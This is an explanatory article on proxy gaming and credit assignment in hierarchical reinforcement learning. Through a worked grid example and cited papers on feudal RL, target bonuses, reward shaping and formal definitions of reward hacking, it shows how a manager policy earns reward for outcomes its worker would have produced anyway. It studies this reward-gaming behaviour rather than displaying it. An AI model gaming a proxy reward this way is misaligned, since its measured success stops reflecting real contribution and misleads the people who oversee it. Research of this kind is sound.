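# Proxy gaming in hierarchical agents: managers credited for what their workers would have done anyway

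## Managers, workers and who is rewarded for what

Hierarchical reinforcement learning methods train agents that make decisions at more than one level. Usually, a high-level controller, called the manager, chooses a target, such as a position to reach, a state to bring about or a subtask to finish, and a low-level controller, the worker, takes the individual actions. Teams of language models are often organised this way too, with one model (the orchestrator) handing subtasks to others (the subagents). Dividing the work helps when the manager's choices lead to a better result than the worker would have achieved alone, but the reward can also rise when they don't.

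In a simple example, a worker moves around a grid scattered with blocks of rubble. It has already learned to walk to the nearest block and remove it, and each removal adds a point to the score. Every few steps the manager names a square. The worker clears that square, the score goes up, and the training algorithm reinforces the manager's choice. But the square was the nearest one with rubble on it, and the worker would have cleared it at the same moment if the manager had named a random square or none at all. The score alone doesn't show that the manager's choice made no difference.

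How easily training produces a manager like this depends a good deal on which reward each level gets, and researchers have tried most combinations.

### Reward, policy and return

A reinforcement-learning agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less: $R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return.

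Policy-gradient methods do this by trial and error. After each action, the algorithm compares the return that followed with the return it had predicted from that state. The difference is called the advantage. If it is positive, the algorithm adjusts the network to make the action more likely next time, and if it is negative, less likely. The update does not depend on why the return was high, so an action that contributed nothing is still reinforced if it came just before a lucky stretch. Over many trials, an action with no effect is made more likely about as often as it is made less likely, so training does not favour it or weed it out.

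### One cycle of a two-level agent

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, a two-level agent that learned to steer a simulated four-legged robot through mazes, push blocks aside and use a block as a bridge.

Every $c$ steps, the manager observes the state $s_t$ and outputs a target $g_t$, which is a desired change in the robot's position and limb posture. At each step, the worker observes the current state and the target and outputs an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns the task reward. The worker's own reward is $-\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$, the negative distance between the target state and the state the robot reaches. A fixed formula adjusts $g_t$ at each step so that the target state stays the same. After $c$ steps, the algorithm credits the manager's choice with the sum of the task rewards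 from those steps, and the manager outputs a new target.

Much of the appeal of a hierarchy is that the manager makes decisions less often than its workers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that acts every 0.03 seconds. A 30-second mission contains 1,000 actions, but a manager that chooses every three seconds makes only ten decisions, so it is far easier to trace a success to one of them.

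HIRO updates both levels at once from stored experience. Because the worker keeps changing, an old record that "this target led to that reward" becomes outdated. Nachum and colleagues correct the record by replacing the target with whichever of ten candidates makes the current worker most likely to repeat the old actions. The candidates are the original target, the movement that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that movement. If the worker ignores its targets, however, all ten candidates fit equally well, and the rewritten record contains no information about what the manager's choice did.

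### Hiding the task reward from the worker

HIRO gives the task reward to the manager alone and rewards the worker only for getting close to targets. This split dates back to Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* in the early 1990s. They modelled their system on a fiefdom, in which each manager has absolute power over the level below and answers to the level above. They named two principles.

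Under reward hiding, a manager rewards its subordinate for doing as instructed, whether or not the instruction was wise. A worker is rewarded for reaching the square its manager named even if going there was useless, and gets nothing if it misses that square, even if its wandering happened to solve the whole task. Under information hiding, each level sees only what it needs. A worker doesn't know what task its manager was given, and the manager doesn't know how the worker did the job, only whether it got done and how much effort it took.

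Reward hiding makes the manager's choices matter. If the worker on the rubble grid is rewarded only for reaching the square the manager names, it no longer has any reason to prefer squares with rubble. When the manager names empty squares, the worker competently goes to them and the score stays at zero. A manager that names squares at random now gets a visibly bad result, so the score carries information about the manager. Information hiding has a similar effect. Dayan and Hinton concede that a subordinate that knew the larger task "could bypass its manager with advantage" in some cases, and the manager in the original grid example was bypassed.

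They tested the scheme on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they divided into quarters, then quarters of quarters, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or order a search within the present region. The feudal system started out slower than ordinary one-level learning, because many early actions went on commands that nobody could yet carry out. Then it overtook, and the same pattern appeared when they moved the goal. (They had made little effort to tune either system, and advise care in reading the curves.)

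Under their learning rule, a manager's estimates change only when every level below did what it was told, so managers learn only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". This prevents a manager from getting credit when a worker disobeys and things turn out well anyway, but the manager can still get false credit when the order matches what the worker was already inclined to do, as on the rubble grid. Such matches should be less common when the task reward is hidden, because the worker has fewer inclinations of its own. They can still occur if old habits or the physics of the environment carry the worker to the place the manager named.

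Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, applied reward hiding to teams with several workers acting at once. In one task, a "speaker" can see which coloured landmark is the right destination but cannot move, while a "listener" can move but doesn't know which landmark is right. They made the speaker the manager and gave it the task reward. They rewarded the listener only for approaching whichever landmark the speaker named. For comparison, they trained the same pair with a shared reward, where every member receives the full reward for the whole system's result.

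With twelve landmarks, the feudal pair finished with an average reward of −7.79 (closer to zero is better), while the two shared-reward methods reached −15.96 and −19.32. A listener that ignores the speaker and walks to the middle of the landmarks gets −19.56, so the weaker shared-reward method did barely better than that. With ten listeners and six landmarks, both shared-reward methods did slightly worse than walking to the middle.

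Reward hiding may not explain the whole gap. With only three landmarks, the better shared-reward method did as well as the feudal pair. Ahilan and Dayan also trained their listeners before the speaker and made the speaker hold each message for eight steps. Without the holding, the feudal pair did only about as well as the better shared-reward method. The task also guarantees that guidance is valuable, because the speaker knows something the listener cannot find out, whereas many real hierarchies have no such guarantee.

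### Shared and mixed rewards

Reward hiding makes the worker learn to obey every command, including ones that no sensible manager would give, and prevents it from learning directly from the task reward. Designers therefore often give the worker some of the task reward too.

At the far end, both levels receive only the task reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of hierarchical methods, gives option-critic as the leading example. An option is a stretch of behaviour with its own policy and stopping rule. The high-level policy picks an option, and the algorithm trains the choice, the behaviour and the stopping rule on the environment's reward, with no separate reward for doing what the option was meant to do. A worker trained this way can become good at the task by itself, so the situation in the rubble grid can arise.

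Dayan and Hinton mention a 1992 system by Jameson in which both levels received the same reward, but the low-level agent also had to make its prediction of future reward depend significantly on what the high-level agent told it. This extra requirement suggests that a shared reward alone gives the low-level agent no incentive to use that information. Jameson's agents learned to balance a pole for long periods.

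Some methods mix these two extremes. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) trains the worker on $R_t + \alpha R^I_t$, the task return plus a weighted return for following the manager, and trains the manager on the task reward alone. The paper calls this a softer version of Dayan and Hinton's rule. *Hieros* (2023), a paper on hierarchical agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, describes adding a target reward to the task reward as a common way to train the lower level. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a different mixture, in which the level below the top manager receives the manager's own advantage as its reward, so it does well when the target it was given turns out better for the manager than expected.

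A worker rewarded both for the task and for meeting its manager's targets may get enough reward from the task to ignore the targets. To prevent this, Vezhnevets and colleagues passed the manager's target through a linear layer with no constant term, so the worker cannot reduce it to a fixed signal and ignore it. This ensures that the target influences the worker's action, but not that the influence helps.

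Their rule for training the manager also deserves a close look. The update is

$$\nabla g_t = A^M_t \, \nabla_\theta \cos(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t),$$

where $A^M_t$ is the manager's advantage, $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and $s_{t+c} - s_t$ is the direction in which the agent actually moved. When things go better than predicted, the rule turns the target towards that direction. It does so whether the target caused the movement or the worker was heading there already. Vezhnevets and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that the worker's movements cluster around the direction it was given, and they reward the worker for making that true. As long as it is true, the rule is sound. If the worker is really following the task reward, the same rule teaches the manager to describe the worker's route after the fact.

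### Paying the manager for targets reached

So far the manager has lived on the task reward. Some designs add a target bonus, extra reward for the manager when the worker reaches the place it named. The motive is reasonable. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when a target leads to a poor result, the manager cannot tell whether the target was a bad idea or the worker was not yet able to reach it. Their remedy adds a fraction of the worker's expected return to the manager's objective:

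$$\eta'_m = \eta_m + \lambda\, \eta_w .$$

Here $\eta_m$ is the manager's expected task return, $\eta_w$ is the worker's expected return for satisfying its targets, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. On a task where a simulated robot collects apples and avoids bombs, a small bonus ($\lambda = 0.01$) raised the best return from 3.04 to 4.10. Somewhat smaller values made the worker better at meeting its targets but did not noticeably improve the task score. Large values slowed training or stopped it.

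The mathematics of this bonus includes a small version of the rubble grid problem. In Kreidieh and colleagues' derivation of how the manager should change its targets, one part holds the worker's action fixed and calculates how moving the target would raise the worker's reward. If that reward measures closeness to the target, this part always moves the target towards wherever the worker is going. Another part accounts for how the worker would respond to a different target, and the task return also influences the manager, so the manager won't necessarily learn to set targets this way. Still, the bonus rewards agreement between target and outcome, whether the worker pursued the manager's target or the manager chose a target the worker was already heading for.

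*HILONet* (2020), on agents that learn by imitation, uses a simpler bonus, which the high-level policy gets only when the low-level policy achieves the target. A second reward is meant to keep the targets moving towards the task's solution. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, instead penalise the manager by the worker's final distance from the target divided by its initial distance. If the worker starts ten units away and ends three away, the ratio is 0.3. They define the ratio as zero, the best possible value, when the worker is already at the target. They keep the task reward as the manager's main signal, which limits the damage this can do, and they know from earlier systems that a manager that accommodates a passive worker can leave the whole agent stuck near its starting point.

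### Credit between levels, and proxy gaming

All these schemes attempt credit assignment, which means working out which decisions or agents caused a reward. Bista notes that in a hierarchy one has to find the step that mattered and also decide whether a bad outcome was the manager's fault for choosing a poor target or the worker's for failing to reach it. The discussion is mostly about blame. The same question applies to good outcomes, but people ask it less often, presumably because they don't look for faults when the score is high. For a worker that ignores its targets, Bista suggests checking how close it gets to them and how often it succeeds, but both figures would look excellent on the rubble grid.

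There is less research on this than one might expect. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) still present the feudal split as one of the standard arrangements, and they observe that many methods take the rewards for both levels as given while few people study how to design them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models that appeared between January 2024 and July 2026. Its coders examined 42 of them in full, and four of those dealt with several agents. The 42 were not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide to the field.

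Proxy gaming means raising a measured reward in a way that does not serve, or that harms, what the reward was meant to measure. A target bonus is a clear candidate. Designers add it because reaching a target usually indicates sensible guidance, but a manager can collect it without guiding anyone by choosing the square the worker already occupies as the target. The term fits less well under a shared reward, because the rubble has been cleared and the points reflect real work, even though the manager did not contribute to it.

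## A worked example of credit without help

Adding numbers to the rubble grid shows when a manager that makes no difference gets the highest reward and when it doesn't. The numbers are made up for illustration.

The grid now has three blocks, at positions A, B and C, each worth 1 to the team. A and B lie near the worker's starting point, while C lies behind a wall. The manager names one position as the worker's target at the start of each episode. With no target, the worker clears A and B with probability 0.9 each and C with probability 0.1. This unguided worker is the baseline for judging the manager.

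Naming A or B changes nothing, since the worker was already heading there. If the manager names C, the worker goes round the wall and clears C half the time. The detour takes time, so the worker's chances at A and B drop to 0.8.

| Manager names | Chance at A | Chance at B | Chance at C | Expected team reward | Chance of clearing the target | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | – | – |
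| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Uplift is how much naming a position changes the chance of clearing it. For C it is 0.4, twice the team's actual gain of 0.2, because the detour loses 0.1 at each of A and B.

Under a shared reward, the manager does best by naming C. The total includes the 0.9 from A whichever position the manager names, so naming A earns nothing extra. A manager that always names A gets 1.9, which is good but below the maximum. The worker reaches 90% of that manager's targets, compared with 50% for a manager that names C, so ranking the two managers by how often the worker reaches its target would favor the wrong one.

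### Adding a target bonus

Now suppose the manager also receives a bonus $b$ whenever the worker clears the position it named. Its expected reward becomes

$$\text{A: } 1.9 + 0.9b, \qquad \text{C: } 2.1 + 0.5b.$$

The two are equal at $b = 0.5$. Above that, the manager does better by naming A. When $b = 1$, A yields 2.8 and C yields 2.6, even though the team clears fewer blocks when the manager names A.

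The threshold is the team's gain from C divided by the difference in how often the worker clears the two targets, here $0.2 / 0.4$. It therefore moves as the worker improves. If $c$ is the worker's chance of clearing C when told to, and the chances at A and B stay at 0.8, the threshold is

$$b^* = \frac{c - 0.3}{0.9 - c}.$$

When $c$ is below 0.3, the manager is right to avoid naming C, because doing so makes the team worse off. At $c = 0.35$, C is slightly better for the team, but a bonus of only 0.09 is enough to make the manager prefer A. At $c = 0.8$ it would take a bonus of 5, and once $c$ reaches 0.9 no bonus is large enough. A bonus that would be harmless with a fully trained worker can therefore make the manager choose A early in training. If the manager then stops naming C, the worker gets little practice at it and $c$ may never rise.

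### When the worker ignores its targets

A worker that ignores its manager clears A, B and C with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, whichever position the manager names. The shared reward is then 1.9 for every choice, so the manager has no reason to prefer any position.

Any positive bonus breaks the tie. A and B yield $1.9 + 0.9b$ and C yields $1.9 + 0.1b$, so a bonus of 0.01 puts A and B ahead of C by 0.008. The team loses nothing, because no choice of target could have helped it, but the bonus now trains the manager to forecast where the worker will go. Kreidieh and colleagues kept the weight on their version of the bonus between 0.005 and 0.02, depending on the task. Small weights are a sensible precaution when the task reward favours better targets, but when the reward is the same for every target, a small weight favours the same targets as a large one.

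### How the manager's preference changes in training

The comparison so far has been between finished policies, but a manager has to learn its policy and may not learn the better one.

Take a manager that chooses only between A and C. It keeps a number for each, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of naming C is

$$p = \frac{e^{\theta_C}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_C}}.$$

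If $V_A$ and $V_C$ are the expected rewards for the two choices, the manager's expected reward is $(1-p)V_A + pV_C$. Raising $\theta_C$ slightly raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the gradient on the logit for C is

$$p(1-p)(V_C - V_A).$$

*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression, multiplied by the learning rate, for the average change in the better option's logit after one update.

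With no bonus, the value gap is 0.2. A manager that names C half the time ($p = 0.5$) has a gradient of $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. If it names C only 5% of the time, the gradient is $0.0475 \times 0.2 = 0.0095$, less than a fifth as large, even though C is just as good as before. With a bonus of 1, the gap becomes −0.2 and the gradient at $p = 0.5$ is −0.05, so training moves the manager away from C as fast as it would move it towards C without the bonus.

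The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. A manager that rarely names C gets little evidence about it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and exact average gradients, the manager needs about 620 updates to raise its probability of naming C from 5% to 50%. It needs about 2,700 if it starts from 1%, and about 25,000 if it starts from 0.1%.

### Staying on A without a bonus

Those figures leave out noise. If the worker's successes at the three positions are independent, a single episode in which the manager names C scores lower than a single episode in which it names A about 21% of the time. Another 41% of the time the two score the same. So in well over half of such comparisons the better choice doesn't look better. (How many episodes it takes to tell them apart reliably is a matter for the later section on measurement.)

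Luck matters most at the start, when each update can move the probabilities a long way. The basic policy-gradient algorithm that Mei, Dai and colleagues study doesn't compare the return with a prediction, so any positive reward makes the preceding choice more likely. Suppose the learning rate is 1, the manager starts at 50:50, and in the first episode it names A and the worker clears two blocks. The logit for A rises by 1 and the logit for C falls by 1, which takes the probability of naming C from 50% to 12%. If the manager had named C and the worker had cleared the same two blocks, that probability would have risen to 88%. Most current methods subtract a prediction of the return, which removes most of this effect when the prediction is good, but predictions are poor early in training.

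In theory the manager recovers. Mei, Dai and colleagues proved that this algorithm reaches the best option with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided no two options have the same average reward. But this guarantee holds only in the limit, and their simulations show that approaching it can take a long time. They used four options with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and ran each learning rate ten times. At rates of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. At a rate of 100, one run in ten was still stuck making bad choices after a million steps, and at 1,000 three were. Nobody would choose such large learning rates for a neural network, but the guarantee covers them too.

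The problem gets worse with more than two targets, even without noise. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace it to options that are worse than the one the policy currently favours. On average, a choice's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, defined here as its expected reward minus the policy's average. Bad options pull that average down, which puts the current favourite above it.

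Suppose the grid also has a distant position D, and naming it wastes so much of the worker's time that the team's expected reward falls to 1.0. The manager names A 85% of the time, C 5% and D 10%, for an average reward of 1.82. A's advantage is 0.08 and C's is 0.28, but A's logit grows at $0.85 \times 0.08 = 0.068$ and C's at $0.05 \times 0.28 = 0.014$. The manager correctly learns to avoid D, but the probability it takes from D goes to A, and the probability of naming C falls for a while, even though C is the best choice and the gradients are exact.

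Mei and Osband give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that initially chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Ordinary policy gradient moves towards a suboptimal action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape it. Their alternative escapes much faster because it gives less weight to bad outcomes from rare actions. They also construct a case where this method can fail when one network has to serve several states with conflicting requirements, as a manager's network usually does.

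Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, adds the noise back, using a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm. With two options, the average drift is always toward the better one, but the learning rate must stay below the value gap to keep losses low, a result Lattimore cites from Baudry and colleagues. With many options, two of them nearly equal and the rest far worse, the policy drops the bad ones quickly and meanwhile comes to favour one of the good two at random. That leaves a two-option problem, possibly with a very bad starting point. Avoiding this can require a learning rate that shrinks with the square of the gap, so halving the gap means cutting the rate to a quarter. Lattimore's construction needs more than a handful of options and probably doesn't work with three, but a manager that can name any square on a large grid has enough.

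The extreme case is a flat reward, which is the same whichever option the manager names. The manager's probabilities then have no drift, only noise, and Lattimore's equations imply that the noise shrinks as one probability approaches 1. A manager whose worker ignores it can therefore come to name A nearly every time and keep doing so for a long while, even though this earns no bonus and benefits no one. This makes the strength of a manager's preference weak evidence of whether its choices matter.

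### Bonuses in real designs

Few published systems use exactly the bonus in the example, but several give the manager extra reward for related things.

In *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a small agent to operate desktop software. Its manager picks one of four kinds of action, such as a single key press or a mouse movement, and a lower-level policy picks the key or screen region. The manager gets a base reward when its choice matches the next step in a labelled sequence, plus a bonus that grows with each consecutive match. The researchers set this streak bonus at 5 for the manager and 1 for the lower level. The manager's reward doesn't depend on whether the lower level then presses the right key.

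This differs from a target bonus because the label fixes the right answer in advance, so the manager can't collect the reward by naming something easy. In the three-position example, a bonus for naming C, with C as the labelled answer, would only widen C's lead. But if the labeller had marked A, a bonus above 0.2 would make A the manager's best choice. The reward is only as good as the labels, because it measures agreement with them instead of the effect of the manager's choice on the result.

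Other designs come closer to the example because they reward ease or reliability. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes an agent whose high-level reward includes a term for proposing subgoals that are not too hard to reach from the current state. The term is meant to make exploration more efficient, since a manager learns very little from subgoals the worker can't reach. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) describes a method that separates reliable subgoals from unreliable ones, and notes that the agent can become conservative and avoid regions where it has failed before. To counter this, the method adds a second high-level policy used only for exploration. In the example, such a policy would still send the worker to C occasionally, whatever the main policy preferred.

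The clearest case is *S3* (stable subgoal selection; Srivastava and Jerath, 2026), which trains a model to predict where the worker will end up after a fixed number of steps, given its current state and target. The model outputs a distribution of possible end points, and the manager loses reward in proportion to the variance of that distribution. In the paper's example, the manager is unsure whether the worker can squeeze through a narrow doorway but confident that it can reach a nearby hallway junction. The manager chooses the junction, although the worker can reach both.

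They tested S3 on three tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, training each method for five million steps with five random seeds. In Ant Fall, the robot has to push a block into a gap to make a bridge and then cross it, and a bad push ruins the episode. S3 succeeded in 37.4% of episodes, compared with 5.9% for HIRO and none for HRAC, an earlier method that limits the manager to nearby targets. In Ant Maze, where the robot mostly has to walk, S3 and HRAC both scored about 83%. In Ant Push, S3 scored 18.6%, HRAC 18.0% and HIRO 13.4%, but the errors were too large to rank them.

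So rewarding reliability can help a lot where mistakes are irreversible. S3's manager is also unlikely to have been getting credit without helping, since S3, like HIRO, rewards its worker only for approaching the target. The risk in this design is instead that, when the only route to the goal goes through the doorway, the manager may avoid the doorway unless the task reward outweighs the penalty for choosing it.

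A variance penalty also treats consistent failure the same as consistent success. If clearing the target counts as 1 and failing as 0, the variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ for A and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for C, so the penalty favours A, much as a target bonus would. But a worker that ignores its targets almost never clears C, so its variance there is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, the same as for A. In that flat case the variance penalty treats the two targets alike, whereas the target bonus favours A.

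### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Srivastava and Jerath say that their extra reward does not change which policy is best for the manager. They base this on potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) as a way to give an agent hints without changing its task.

The designer picks a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state. For each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent then receives an extra

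$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. It gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it leaves. Say the potential is 1 at the gap in the wall and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Walking to the gap earns 0.9. Walking away again costs 1, but one step later, so after discounting it costs 0.9 and the round trip earns nothing. If the designer had simply paid 0.9 for every arrival at the gap, the worker could have collected reward all day by stepping in and out of it. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to extra rewards that lack the potential form.

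The same cancellation works over any path. Each potential that the agent gains on arriving in a state, it pays back on leaving, so over $T$ steps the extra rewards add up to

$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that does end, the designer has to make that term the same for every policy, usually by setting the potential of every final state to zero. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ. Under this condition, shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other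 extra reward for transitions may lead to a worse policy, unless it only rescales the original reward.

In the three-position example, the manager makes one decision per episode. Potential-based shaping adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ whether the manager names A or C, so C stays 0.2 ahead. A target bonus adds $0.9b$ for A and $0.5b$ for C, and no later term subtracts it. Assigning a potential of $b$ to every final state in which the worker has cleared its target would reproduce the bonus exactly, apart from discounting, but it would break the rule that final states have a potential of zero.

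Shaping of this kind won't help the manager discover C either, because it adds the same amount to both choices. It is more useful in longer tasks. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora that shaping simple learners that store a value for each action in a table has the same effect as giving them better initial estimates, which later experience can correct. The theorem covers which policy is best but doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it sooner.

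The theorem does not cover S3, whose potential depends on the target as well as the state. As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains, an agent with that kind of potential has to add it back when comparing actions, or its choices may change. Srivastava and Jerath's printed algorithm omits this step and does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. In a long episode, the manager recovers most of each penalty at its next decision, but it never recovers the penalty for its last choice. In an episode with a single decision, it therefore bears the whole penalty. With the variances of 0.09 and 0.25 from the example and a penalty weight $\beta$, A yields $1.9 - 0.09\beta$ and C yields $2.1 - 0.25\beta$, so A yields more when $\beta$ exceeds 1.25.

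Another difficulty is that S3 computes its potential from a model that keeps changing during training, along with the worker it describes. In a review, Bahrpeyma allows potentials to change over time under certain conditions, but warns against claiming that the best policy in the original task stays the same when the potential depends on the learner's own parameters, stored experience or current policy. Srivastava and Jerath also tune $\beta$ so that the extra reward stays small next to the task reward. This is a reasonable safeguard, but an exact guarantee would make it unnecessary for protecting the best policy, though a large $\beta$ might still slow learning.

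## When the pattern is proxy gaming and when it is not

Suppose that in a training log from the three-position grid, the manager names A in nearly every episode, the worker clears A 90% of the time, and the team averages 1.9 blocks. At least four different managers could have produced this log, and only one of them is gaming a proxy.

### Four managers with the same record

| Manager | Situation | Its reward for A and for C | Team reward lost | What would change its targets |
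|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | The worker ignores its targets | 1.9 and 1.9 | none | A worker that responds to targets |
| Forecaster | The worker responds, and the target bonus is 1 | 2.8 and 2.6 | 0.2 | A bonus below 0.5, or none |
| Hands-off | The worker responds, but detours to C seldom succeed | 1.9 and 1.8 | none | A worker that is better at C |
| Stuck | The worker responds, and there is no bonus | 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.2 | More attempts at C |

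None of these managers has to understand what it is doing. Each is a network that is likely to name A after training. Even the forecaster doesn't need a model of the worker, because "forecasting" here only means that its targets match where the worker was going anyway.

The indifferent manager receives the shared reward, and every policy available to it gets the maximum. It names A because of its starting settings or noise in training. Changing how much team results count toward the manager's reward won't help. The designer has to change the worker, for example by hiding the task reward from it.

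The forecaster maximises the shared reward plus the bonus. It lowers the team's reward by 0.2 when the worker would have responded to a better target, and has no effect on it when the worker ignores targets. The extra reward for easily reached subgoals in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* creates a similar incentive. On its own, a reward for short distances would be highest when the manager chooses the worker's current position as the subgoal.

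The hands-off manager also aims to maximise the shared reward, and it succeeds. In its version of the grid, naming C raises the chance of clearing C only from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers the chance of clearing A and B by 0.1 each, so the team's expected reward would drop to 1.8. Interrupting a worker that does well alone can make the results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single language-model agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and total compute the same. When a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tended to make the results worse. In a planning game, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% below the single agent, but on financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with an orchestrator scored 81% above it.

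The fixed compute budget matters because messages between agents used up tokens that a single agent could have spent on the task. The 45% figure is only a rule of thumb, since it comes from a regression that explains a little over a third of the variation in results.

The stuck manager has learned the wrong policy from the right reward. How long it stays stuck depends on the learning algorithm. Ordinary policy gradient takes smaller steps as the manager's probability of naming A approaches 1. *Small steps no more* shows that the probability of naming anything else therefore falls no faster than about $1/t$ after $t$ updates. Because the sum of $1/t$ over all updates is infinite, the manager keeps trying something else now and then.

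Natural policy gradient, a variant that often learns faster, divides the step by the probability of the chosen action, which removes this brake. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested it on two options with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. They subtracted a baseline of −1 from each reward, so even the worthless option looked good whenever the agent picked it. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and the share that settled on the worthless option rose from 5% at the smallest step to 14% and then 22% at the largest. They also proved that such a run can keep choosing it forever.

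Reducing noise doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a three-option example, Chung and colleagues showed that the baseline with the least variance can still leave the agent stuck on a worse option, while a noisier baseline always leads to the best one. They also proved that the algorithm converges if it samples every option often enough. For the stuck manager, that means naming C regularly during training, even when C looks like a poor choice.

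### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a proxy reward can mislead a learner. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy and under the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

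$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

The definition requires that some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, but it doesn't require intent. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" a proxy to mean running any search process that tends to move towards higher proxy reward.

In the grid example, the policy is the manager's, and the worker is part of the environment. The true reward is the number of blocks cleared, and the proxy adds a bonus of 1. When the manager switches from C to A, the proxy rises from 2.6 to 2.8 while the true reward falls from 2.1 to 1.9, so this pair of rewards is hackable. The forecaster has made this switch. The bonus needed to make the manager prefer A rises as the worker gets better at C, so the same bonus can become hackable in this way, or stop being hackable,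 as the worker's skill changes.

A shared reward that equals the true objective can't be hacked in this sense, because the two returns are the same number and cannot move in opposite directions. The faults of the indifferent and stuck managers are faults of credit assignment. Training reinforces the indifferent manager for results that it didn't cause, and it gives the stuck manager too little evidence about C to credit C properly. The hands-off manager has no fault to explain. (If the shared reward itself leaves something out, say because the designer wanted a clear path and the reward only counts blocks, then the whole system can hack it, but so could an agent with no manager.)

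The forecaster also doesn't meet the definition when its worker ignores targets, because the true reward is then always 1.9 and no change in the forecaster's policy can lower it. The forecaster still receives a bonus that the designer meant to reward guidance, so it is gaming a proxy in the broader sense, even though it does no harm.

In another respect, the definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains every policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be constant. If the bonus is only 0.1 and we add the distant position D, where the team averages 1.0 and the worker clears D 60% of the time when told to, C is still the best target under both rewards. But if a manager that names C 83% of the time and D 17% of the time switches to always naming A, the proxy rises from 1.965 to 1.99 while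 the true reward falls from 1.913 to 1.9. The pair is therefore hackable, even though a manager that fully maximised the proxy would name C every time. Skalse and colleagues also note that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

For finite sets of policies, they proved a more encouraging theorem, that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the first theorem from a more general result and makes what it calls a minor correction to the second, requiring that the policies not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they visit each state and take each action there. A manager whose only policies are always naming A and always naming C breaks this condition, since two points always lie on a line. Any bonus then preserves the order of the two choices, reverses it or, at exactly 0.5, makes them equal. The correction does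 not affect the grid example.

### Measuring against a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), argue that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for how low the true reward must fall, and they use the true reward of a reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng restate this definition in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). They say hacking occurs when the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated under the reference policy, but a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

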